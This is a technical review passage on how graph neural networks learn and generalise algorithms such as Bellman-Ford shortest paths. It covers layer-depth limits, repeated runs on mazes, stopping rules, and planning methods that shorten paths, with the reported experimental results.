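Nerem and colleagues prove that if a network with minimum aggregation comes close enough to the lowest possible loss on a particular set of small graphs, it must carry out the Bellman-Ford algorithm on every graph. Low error on a few small graphs usually guarantees nothing about large ones.

The network has L layers and has to learn K steps of the algorithm, where L is at least K. Within each layer, small networks with m layers of their own compute the messages and updates. The input at each node is its current distance estimate, and the target is its estimate K steps later. The training set contains four kinds of graph:

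- a single edge of weight 1
- a path of two edges with weights 1 and 0
- paths of K + 1 edges, in which the first edge has a weight from 0 to 2K, one later edge has weight 0 or 2K + 1, and all others have weight 0
- a ladder-shaped graph with 2K + 2 nodes

For K = 2, the largest of these graphs has only six nodes. Many different functions could fit so few examples, so the loss includes a penalty for complexity:

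loss = average absolute error + η × (number of non-zero weights in the network)

The proof has four steps:

1. A network can copy K steps of Bellman-Ford exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights. If m, L and K are all 2, this is 10 weights. The loss is then η times this number.
2. A network with fewer non-zero weights gives the same output at two nodes whose correct values differ by 1, either at the ends of the single edge or at the end of the ladder. The constant η is small enough that this error costs more than the entire penalty for the exact copy.
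3. A network close to the lowest loss must therefore have exactly mL + mK + K non-zero weights. With so few, each of its K working layers reduces to μ × min(neighbour's estimate + ν × edge weight), which leaves only the two numbers μ and ν to determine.
4. The paths have enough different edge weights to force these numbers close to values that reproduce Bellman-Ford.

Let d be the length of the shortest path from the source to a node among paths with at most K edges, and let M be the number of nodes in the training set that count towards the error. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, and ε is smaller than η, then the output at every node of every graph lies between (1 − Mε)d and (1 + Mε)d. The theorem requires non-negative edge weights whose sum is below the large number that stands for infinity.

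The theorem covers graphs of any size, but only K steps of the algorithm. On a graph with a million nodes, a network that has learned two steps gives correct distances only where the shortest path has at most two edges. To handle longer paths, it has to run again on its own output.

### Why K steps need K layers

The ladder also proves that no network with minimum aggregation can carry out K steps with fewer than K layers. It has two rows of nodes, v0 to vK and u0 to uK. Edges along a row have weight 0, and diagonal edges between neighbouring columns have weight 1. The source is v0. For K = 2, Bellman-Ford gives these estimates:

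| | v0 | v1 | v2 | u0 | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the start, the two nodes in each column have equal values, except in column 0. Suppose the two nodes in column k have equal values, and so do the two in each neighbouring column. Each node in column k has one edge of weight 0 and one of weight 1 to each neighbouring column, so both receive the same messages and their values remain equal. The difference between the rows can therefore spread by at most one column per layer. After K − 1 layers, vK and uK still have the same output, although their correct values are 0 and 1.

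The distance argument already implies that information needs K layers to travel from v0 to vK. On the ladder, the network needs K layers that each use both the edge weights and the neighbours' values. A layer that doesn't use the edge weights cannot spread the difference, because both nodes in a column have the same neighbours, and neither can a layer that doesn't use the neighbours' values.

### Running a two-step network three times

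Ordinary training cannot minimise the number of non-zero weights directly, because that number changes in jumps. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues instead penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which also pushes many weights to zero. They trained two-layer networks on two steps of Bellman-Ford and tested them on 200 graphs with up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

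They also ran each network three times in a row to carry out six steps. The test graphs were random graphs in which nodes had five neighbours on average.

| Nodes | No penalty, one run | No penalty, three runs | With penalty, one run | With penalty, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |
| 500 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |

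Without the penalty, the error was three to five times as large after three runs as after one, while adding the penalty kept it almost unchanged. A network can therefore look accurate after one run even if the step it learned works poorly when repeated.

This experiment used only three runs, so it does not test much longer paths, where small errors could build up. If each run made every estimate 0.35% too high, the estimate at the end of a path of 100 equal edges would be about 9.5% too high after 50 runs, or 100 steps. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out.

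*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training and measured which of the network's 18,240 internal connections affected its output. It compared the network's behaviour on normal inputs with its behaviour on corrupted ones, in which all edge weights were zero and the starting values of the source and the other nodes were swapped. Three of the four ways of scoring connections picked out the 10-weight circuit that the theory predicts.

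This circuit emerged from a larger one long after the network had become accurate on the test graphs. Test accuracy after a single run is therefore a poor guide to when the exact step has formed, and longer training may be worthwhile if the network will later repeat the step many times. He and his colleagues also trained a network to compute distances and which nodes the source can reach. The network learned a shortcut, deriving reachability from its distance estimate instead of searching separately.

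### Fewer training graphs and other algorithms

A later theorem, in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026), needs only K + 1 training paths. Its loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, with a different strength for each layer, so ordinary training can minimise that loss directly. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, and ε is less than 1/2, the trained network computes every K-step distance d to within ε(d + 1).

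The proof assumes exactly K layers and messages that contain a single value. The edge weights in the training paths and the strength of the penalty grow exponentially with K. Learning 100 steps at once this way would be impractical, which is a reason to learn a few steps and repeat them.

Wittig and colleagues compared both approaches on a mixture of random, complete, star-shaped and path graphs with 64 nodes. The error is the difference between the output and the correct value d, divided by d + 1.

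| Network | Steps of Bellman-Ford | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 2 | 0.0032 |
| Two layers | 3 | 1.54 |
| Three layers | 3 | 0.0075 |
| Two layers, run twice | 4 | 0.0040 |

As the theory requires, the two-layer network failed when it had to predict three steps in one run. The network that had learned two steps carried out four steps with little extra error when it was run twice. The error for two steps was still only 0.0033 on graphs with 1,024 nodes, so larger graph size alone was not a problem.

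Both theorems assume a low loss and do not guarantee that training will reach it. Wittig and colleagues also prove a more general result for networks with minimum, maximum or mean aggregation. It applies if small changes to the input cause only limited changes in the network's output and in the correct answer, and if a finite training set has an example close to every possible input. Low training error then implies low error on every possible input. For most algorithms, however, the result does not give a practical way to find such a training set.

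The knapsack problem shows what "inputs of any size" means in these results. The task is to choose the items with the greatest total value that fit within a weight limit. It becomes a shortest-path problem on a graph with one column of nodes per item, where an edge to the next column represents taking or leaving an item. Finding the best set of items takes one round per item, so a network with a fixed number of rounds can learn to handle any weight limit, but not any number of items.

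Some algorithms need no more rounds on larger graphs than on smaller ones. PageRank, which scores web pages by the links that point to them, multiplies the influence passed along each link by a damping factor, often 0.85. Wittig and colleagues point out that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy depends only on this factor. With a factor of 0.85, the remaining error falls below 1% after 29 rounds. Damping also limits the buildup of errors made by the layer. If each round reduces old errors to 85% of their size and adds a new error of at most δ, the total stays below δ/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7δ. Shortest-path computations don't damp errors in this way, because each step has to pass on the full distance so far.

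### Larger mazes and different mazes

Test problems can differ from training problems in ways other than size. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net and PI-Net, two networks from earlier research that solve mazes by repeating the same block of layers. These networks take the maze as an image rather than a graph, but the same question about repetition applies. Both had trained on 9 × 9 mazes without loops, whose starting cell was always a dead end.

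Both networks did well on larger mazes of this kind. After 3,000 rounds, DT-Net solved every test maze, including all 100 of size 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect on smaller mazes but became less accurate beyond 59 × 59.

Knutson and colleagues then let the starting cell have more than one open neighbour. On 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Accuracy fell further with more open neighbours, and running extra rounds did not help. The share of failures stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, so the networks could handle longer paths even though a small change at the start caused errors.

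DT-Net also failed on mazes with loops, leaving the loops in its answers. Its output matched that of a simple algorithm called dead-end filling in 98.8% of about 143,000 tests on mazes with and without loops. This algorithm repeatedly blocks any open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the target. Only the correct path remains if the maze has no loops, but otherwise the loops remain too.

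But DT-Net often failed when the starting cell had several neighbours, a case that dead-end filling still solves. So it had learned something that closely matches dead-end filling on its training mazes but differs from it on others. Adding even a few mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes, although more varied training did not help the networks handle larger mazes.

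The way these networks were trained probably helps explain why they could run for so long. In training, DT-Net ran for a random number of rounds, then learned to produce the solution after a second random number of rounds, starting from where the first run ended. PI-Net started from random values in half of its training examples, and the number of rounds varied. Both methods train the step to work from many intermediate states, not just after a set number of rounds.

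Training on long runs takes a lot of memory, because computing the gradient normally requires storing the results of every round. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by computing gradients only for the last part of each run. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, increasing this part from 12 to 24 rounds more than doubled the accuracy of one of the networks. Networks trained with gradients over more rounds also benefited more from extra rounds at test time.

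### When to stop

A recurrent network also needs a rule for when to stop. Running n − 1 rounds, the most Bellman-Ford needs on a graph with n nodes, is safe but often wasteful. For hop distances on a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the network would run 999 rounds when 10 are enough.

A node cannot reliably determine on its own when to stop. If the mark is 40 edges away, the node's estimate stays at infinity for 39 rounds before it changes. A rule such as "stop after 10 rounds without a change" ends the computation too early, and any longer fixed wait fails on a long enough path.

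More complicated local rules have the same problem if the network is anonymous and receives no information about the size of the graph. Suppose a node in a ring without a mark stops after T rounds and outputs "no mark". In a marked ring long enough that some node is more than T edges from the mark, that node has the same vector in each of the first T rounds as the node in the unmarked ring. It therefore also stops after T rounds and wrongly outputs "no mark".

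The network can avoid this by stopping only when a round leaves every node's vector unchanged. While a signal is still spreading, it changes the vectors of the nodes it has just reached, so the network keeps running. Once a round changes nothing, the next round would start from the same vectors and change nothing either, so the result is final. Checking for this requires a readout after every round, but each node only has to contribute one bit indicating whether its vector changed.

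Learned layers often keep making small changes, so in practice people stop the network when the changes fall below some threshold. This rule can stop the network too early. In a corridor of 1,000 cells, a signal may change only one cell per round, so the average change across all cells can be tiny long before the signal reaches the end. The rule can also fail to stop the network at all, because the changes may never become small. Knutson and colleagues found mazes on which DT-Net gave correct answers, but its internal values kept alternating between two states, or between two loops of states, even after 3,000 rounds. PI-Net consistently settled on a single state, so the rule suits it better.

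Another approach is to learn when to stop. In the networks of Salvatori and colleagues, each node v computes a score q(v) for how likely its current answer is to be correct. The network combines these scores into

q = −ln Σ exp(−q(v)), summed over all nodes v

This is a smooth version of the minimum, so one node with a very low score is enough to keep the whole network running. It works much like the unanimous vote, except that each node's score estimates whether its answer is correct, not whether it has stopped changing. If all n nodes have the same score s, the combined score is s − ln n, so a larger graph needs higher individual scores to reach the same threshold.

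Salvatori and colleagues trained a network with 32,000 weights on 30 × 30 mazes and tested it on mazes of up to 120 × 120. With a fixed budget of 2,048 steps, each consisting of many rounds of message passing, it solved 81% of the 90 × 90 mazes and 47% of the 120 × 120 mazes. It solved far fewer when it used its learned scores to decide when to stop. The scores were also poor at choosing among several attempts at the same maze. The network had learned them only from 30 × 30 mazes, so the ability to judge whether an answer is finished can also fail to generalise to larger graphs.

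## Shortening the paths by changing the graph or the states

A network with a fixed number of layers can use distant information if another program first brings that information closer. The program can add facts to the state, add edges to the graph, or search ahead. Information still crosses only one edge per layer, but one added edge can replace a path of many edges in the original graph. Computing the extra facts, edges or states takes time and memory, usually more for larger instances.

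### Adding derived facts to the state

A derived atom is a fact that a program computes from the other facts in a state. In Spanner\*, facts of the form link(x, y) connect each location in the corridor to the next one on the way to the exit. Ståhlberg and colleagues added derived atoms of the form link⁺(x, y), which hold whenever a chain of links of any length leads from x to y. In a corridor of five locations, the first location has four link⁺ facts leading onwards, the second has three, and the exit has none. The number of these facts at each location equals its distance to the exit, so a single layer can find the distance by counting them, however long the corridor is.

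The network pools messages with a smooth maximum, which is poorly suited to counting because going from 50 equal messages to 51 changes the result by only about 0.002. A second layer makes exact counting possible. The first layer marks the agent's location, the second passes the mark to every location ahead, and the readout adds up the locations that received it.

Ståhlberg and colleagues compared three networks on 36 test instances. To save time, they used instances with up to 50 locations in place of those with more than 100.

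| Layers | Added link⁺ facts | Solved greedily | Solved when avoiding visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 8 | 12 (33%) |
| 5 | Yes | 28 | 31 (86%) |
| 2 | Yes | 36 | 36 (100%) |

In this design, ten layers and a readout can measure distances of at most 18 edges, and two layers at most 2, so the two-layer network succeeds in long corridors because of the added facts. Ståhlberg and colleagues think the five-layer network did worse because it overfitted its training instances. They did not report results for a ten-layer network with the added facts, so the table does not show the effect of the facts at constant depth.

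The number of added facts grows with the square of the corridor's length. Ståhlberg and colleagues put it at 10,000 for 100 locations, which made training and testing much slower. (If the facts lead only towards the exit, 4,950 are enough, but the growth is still quadratic.)

Counting the locations the robot can reach gives the distance in a corridor because every step towards the exit leaves exactly one fewer location ahead. This is not true in a grid. In an open 10 × 10 grid where the robot can move in all four directions, every cell can reach the other 99, so the count is the same everywhere. If the robot can move only right and down, the count still does not determine the distance. From a cell three columns and three rows from the exit in the bottom right corner, the robot can reach 15 other cells, and the distance is 6. From a cell seven columns and one row away, it can also reach 15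 others, but the distance is 8.

Derived facts can also supply logical features that a network cannot compute at any depth. For Logistics, Ståhlberg and colleagues added four kinds of fact, such as which city a package is in. With these facts, the policy solved all 28 instances instead of 17 when it avoided visited states, although its plans were 5.6 times as long as optimal ones where these were known. Without the rule against revisiting states, it solved only 4. In both domains, people had to work out which facts were missing before a program could add them.

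### A vector for every pair of objects

A network can learn to combine relations itself if it holds a vector for every pair of nodes instead of every node. Let Dₜ(u,v) be the estimated distance from u to v after t rounds. It starts at 0 if u and v are the same node, at 1 if they share an edge, and at infinity otherwise. Each round joins two known paths:

Dₜ₊₁(u,v) = the smallest value of Dₜ(u,w) + Dₜ(w,v) over all nodes w

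On a path with nodes a through i, the first round computes the distance from a to c, which is 2 edges. The second joins the paths from a to c and from c to e, which gives 4, and the third joins two paths of length 4 to reach i. The greatest distance covered doubles every round, reaching 64 after six rounds and 128 after seven, so a distance of 100 takes seven rounds. First-order formulas gain their longer range by halving distances in the same way.

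A network on n nodes needs n² vectors, and it computes n³ sums per round if it tries every w. For a 625-cell grid, the largest size in the Reward tests, that is 390,625 vectors and about 244 million sums per round.

An edge transformer is a network of this kind. It holds a vector for every pair and updates each vector by weighing the contributions of all intermediate nodes w. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* introduces R-GNN[t], a design that needs less computation because the parameter t limits the joins. With t = 1, the network joins two pairs only if the objects in each pair occur together in some fact. Each increase of t by 1 doubles the length of the paths it can join. In a corridor of 100 cells, t = 1 gives about 900 joins, compared with a million without this limit.

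With t = 1, however, the network can join two single edges into a path of length 2 but cannot join that path to another one. Covering a distance of 100 between two cells by repeated doubling would take t = 7.

The paper tested networks with 30 layers on instances larger than those in training. The policies never returned to a visited state. The table gives the number of instances solved.

| Domain (instances) | No pairs | Pairs without joins | Joins with t = 1 | All joins | Edge transformer |
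|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (20) | 9 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Logistics (20) | 10 | 9 | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Rovers (20) | 9 | 14 | 14 | 11 | not suitable |
| Visitall with coordinates (20) | 5 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 3 |
| Gripper (18) | 18 | 18 | 11 | 18 | 4 |

In the version of Visitall with coordinates, the objects are columns and rows, so a cell is a pair of objects. Joins with t = 1 let each cell exchange information with its neighbours, which is impossible in the network without pairs. The networks ranked in the same order in a smaller test on grids with obstacles. On grids of at most 32 cells, coverage was 60% without pairs, 81% with pairs but no joins, and 100% with t = 1. Information about distance still moves only one cell per layer in these networks, as in ordinary message passing.

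In principle, 30 rounds of doubling would let the two designs with all joins cover more than a billion edges, far more than any test instance required. Yet one did worse than t = 1 in four of the five domains, and the edge transformer did worst in every domain where it ran, solving only 4% of the small grids with obstacles. According to the paper, a network may find the useful joins more easily when it has fewer to choose from. In an edge transformer, the size of the weighing results also depends on the number of objects, so it differs between training and large instances. Memory limits also hurt the network with all joins, which had to use vectors half as wide as the others.

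More joins can also slow training, and the paper attributes the drop in Gripper at t = 1 to this. Raising t above 1 did not improve results in any domain. The results therefore support using pair vectors to address missing logical features, but they don't show whether a planning network can learn to double distances.

### Messages from several hops away

Instead of storing pairs, a network can let each node receive messages from nodes further away. Abboud, Dimitrov and Ceylan (2022), in *Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction*, describe networks in which every layer reads from all nodes up to k hops away. In their basic version, the new vector at u is

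h′(u) = MLP( (1 + ε) h(u) + α₁S₁(u) + … + αₖSₖ(u) )

where MLP is a small neural network, ε is a learned number and Sᵢ(u) is the sum of the vectors at all nodes exactly i edges from u. The learned weights α₁ to αₖ add up to 1. Information travels k edges per layer, so a distance of r takes r/k layers, rounded up.

The program first has to find these groups by running a breadth-first search from every node. This takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of edges, but only once for each graph. When a planning problem involves a robot moving along a corridor, the edges stay the same, so the program can compute the distances once for the whole plan, but in Blocksworld every move changes the edges and the program has to update the distances. Each layer also passes more messages. For example, a cell in the middle of a large open grid has 4 neighbours but 60 other cells within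 five steps.

In DRew, a design by Gutteridge and colleagues, the first layer reads from direct neighbours, the second from nodes up to 2 hops away, the third from nodes up to 3 hops away, and so on. After L layers, information can have travelled 1 + 2 + … + L edges. They also tested a version with delay, in which a node receives the vector that a node k hops away had k − 1 layers earlier. With this delay, information again moves one edge per layer, but it still skips the nodes in between, which would otherwise have to compress it into their own vectors.

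For a corridor of 100 cells, the designs compare as follows:

| Network | Layers needed to cover 99 edges | Messages or joins in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary message passing | 99 | 198 |
| Messages from up to 5 hops | 20 | 970 |
| DRew without delay | 14 | 2,590 |
| DRew with full delay | 99 | 9,900 |
| Pair vectors with all joins | 7 | 1,000,000 |

Abboud and colleagues tested whether their networks could determine if every red node in a graph has at most two blue nodes within h hops. They generated 4,500 pairs of graphs for each value of h, and the two graphs in a pair differed by a single edge.

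| Network | Accuracy, h = 1 (%) | h = 3 (%) | h = 5 (%) | h = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from 1 hop, at least h layers | 99.4 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| Messages from up to 5 hops, 2 layers | 96.4 | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

From h = 3 onwards, the ordinary network did no better than guessing, although it had enough layers for the blue nodes to influence the red ones. Abboud and colleagues attribute this to over-squashing, because the graphs have so many edges that each node receives the same distant signals along many routes. Reading directly from distant nodes avoids this repetition. It also makes the question easier because the network receives the nodes already sorted by distance.

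Gutteridge and colleagues tested networks on rings in which a target node has to output the label, one of five possible, stored on the opposite side. Every network had just enough layers for a signal moving one hop per layer to arrive. A standard GCN already failed with fewer than ten layers, while DRew with full delay was still perfectly accurate with more than 30. Both had the same reach, so DRew's direct connections explain the difference. A network that aggregated over several hops in every layer did better than the GCN but failed at much smaller depths than DRew.

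Results on real molecules are harder to interpret. With k = 10, Abboud and colleagues reduced the error on the QM9 molecules by 54% compared with the best earlier message-passing networks. With k = 1, they had already reduced it by 15%, so part of the gain came from other design choices. DRew raised a GCN's score on one of the peptide tasks from 0.59 to 0.70, but researchers later found that those tasks hardly depend on distant atoms.

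In most versions of DRew, each layer has a separate set of weights for every hop distance, so a 30-layer network has 465 sets instead of 30. The version with delay must also store the vectors from all earlier layers. DRew made large errors in the out-of-range test by Carotti and colleagues, which shows that direct connections do not ensure that a network handles unfamiliar distances.

### Merging nodes into a smaller graph

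Pooling also shortens paths, by merging groups of neighbouring nodes into clusters and passing messages between the clusters. Two clusters share an edge if any member of one shares an edge with any member of the other. Distances in the smaller graph are never longer than in the original, because every path between two nodes becomes a path of equal or shorter length between their clusters.

Suppose a program merges the cells of a 100-cell corridor in pairs, then merges the results in pairs twice more. This leaves a row of 13 clusters, nearly all with eight cells, and a signal can cross it in 12 steps instead of 99. But the number of steps between clusters measures distance only roughly, because two cells whose clusters are 5 steps apart can be from 33 to 47 cells apart.

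The hierarchical network of Carotti and colleagues therefore also keeps the original graph. A clustering program builds the smaller graph once, before the network runs. The network then alternates between the two graphs. Each cluster pools the vectors of its members, the clusters exchange messages, and every node adds its cluster's vector to its next update. The computation per round is proportional to the number of nodes and edges, much less than in networks that process all pairs of nodes. With one smaller graph and a fixed number of rounds, information can travel several times farther, but the distance is still limited.

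Their physics test provides good evidence that the smaller graph carries distant information. On lattices of 16 × 16 points, the network ran only nine steps on the original graph, but its error was lower than that of a prediction using the exact contributions of all points within nine hops. The network could have estimated the more distant contributions from nearby points, but the clusters are a more likely source.

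The gain from the hierarchical network depends heavily on the type of message passing it uses. On ECHO's source-distance task, its average error was 0.035 with GIN message passing but 0.76 with GCN message passing, although GIN and GCN have similar errors on their own.

### Giving the network the distances

In a graph transformer, the edges do not determine which nodes exchange information, so the network needs some other description of the graph. Graphormer, a widely used graph transformer, receives the hop distance between every pair of nodes. When it computes how much weight node u gives to node v, it uses

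score(u,v) = match(u,v) + b(distance from u to v)

where match(u,v) depends on the two nodes' vectors and b is a table with one learned number for each distance. A program finds the distances beforehand by breadth-first search.

If the input already includes the distances between nodes, a network that must output a node's distance to a marked node only has to select the right value. High accuracy on such a task is therefore not evidence that the layers can compute distances from the edges.

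The table b is also finite. Abboud and colleagues prove that a Graphormer with a maximum distance of M is a special case of their design, with k = M − 1 and a readout in every layer. Graphormer therefore treats distances up to M − 1 separately and groups all longer ones together. If no training graph contains a distance of 35, training never adjusts the entry for 35, so the network may handle that distance badly in a larger graph.

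Supplying distances as inputs can make the network almost unnecessary. With one robot and one exit, the search that computes the distances also determines the best move, which is to go to the neighbouring cell closest to the exit. Distances are more useful when they leave part of the problem unsolved, such as the order in which to collect several rewards.

Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation and memory. A lattice of 256 × 256 points has more than four billion ordered pairs, and the graph transformers that Carotti and colleagues tested ran out of memory on it even without training.

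### Searching ahead

In planning, a program can also change which decisions the network has to make. The lookahead policies of Aichmüller and colleagues let the network jump to a state that a search has found, even if it is many actions away. In Delivery, moving n packages takes 2n jumps regardless of grid size, one to pick up each package and one to deliver it.

Earlier policies of this kind ran the network separately on every state that the search found. Aichmüller and colleagues combine these states into one graph, so the network can score them all in one run. Each state has its own new node, with facts only for what differs from the current state. This change reduced the memory needed for training from more than 24 GB to at most 4 GB.

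The search also gives the number of actions needed to reach each state. The network needs these distances in Spanner, where the agent can only walk forwards. Jumping to the farthest spanner loses all the spanners on the way, so the network has to prefer nearer ones. The combined graph therefore includes the distances as extra nodes that stand for search depths, and an additional training objective makes the network learn the order of the depths. Without these nodes, the network solved 86 of the 90 Spanner instances instead of all 90.

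In a comparison on a second set of domains, the policies with and without lookahead used the same state encoding. Those with lookahead again had four times as long to solve each instance.

| Domain (instances) | Solved one action at a time | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reward (99) | 95 | 99 |
| Visitall (100) | 92 | 100 |
| Delivery (80) | 63 | 80 |
| Logistics (100) | 70 | 97 |
| Grid (100) | 24 | 100 |
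| Depots (86) | 8 | 86 |

The gains were small in Reward and Visitall, where an agent's main difficulty is finding the way to the next target. The one-action policy already solved most of those instances, so they may not have required distances longer than it could cover. The larger gains in Logistics and Grid may not come from covering longer distances, because both domains need logical features the basic network lacks.

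How well lookahead works depends on which states the search discards. Aichmüller and colleagues also tried a coarser search, which ignores the types of the objects that it leaves out of a fact. With this search, the policy solved only 48 of the 100 Logistics instances, because the search discarded too many states. In Floortile, where a robot must avoid painting itself into a corner, no version of the policy solved any of the 90 instances. The researchers explain that most failed attempts there provide little useful training data.

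Even one step of search can take too long. In the largest instances of Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, the first state has up to 47 million possible actions, and listing them takes up to ten minutes. The policy with lookahead solved 4 of the 30 hardest instances. Keeping at most 1,000 states at each depth of the search raised this to 10, but it reduced the number of instances solved in Satellite from 88 to 63 of 90 and in Transport from 86 to 73.
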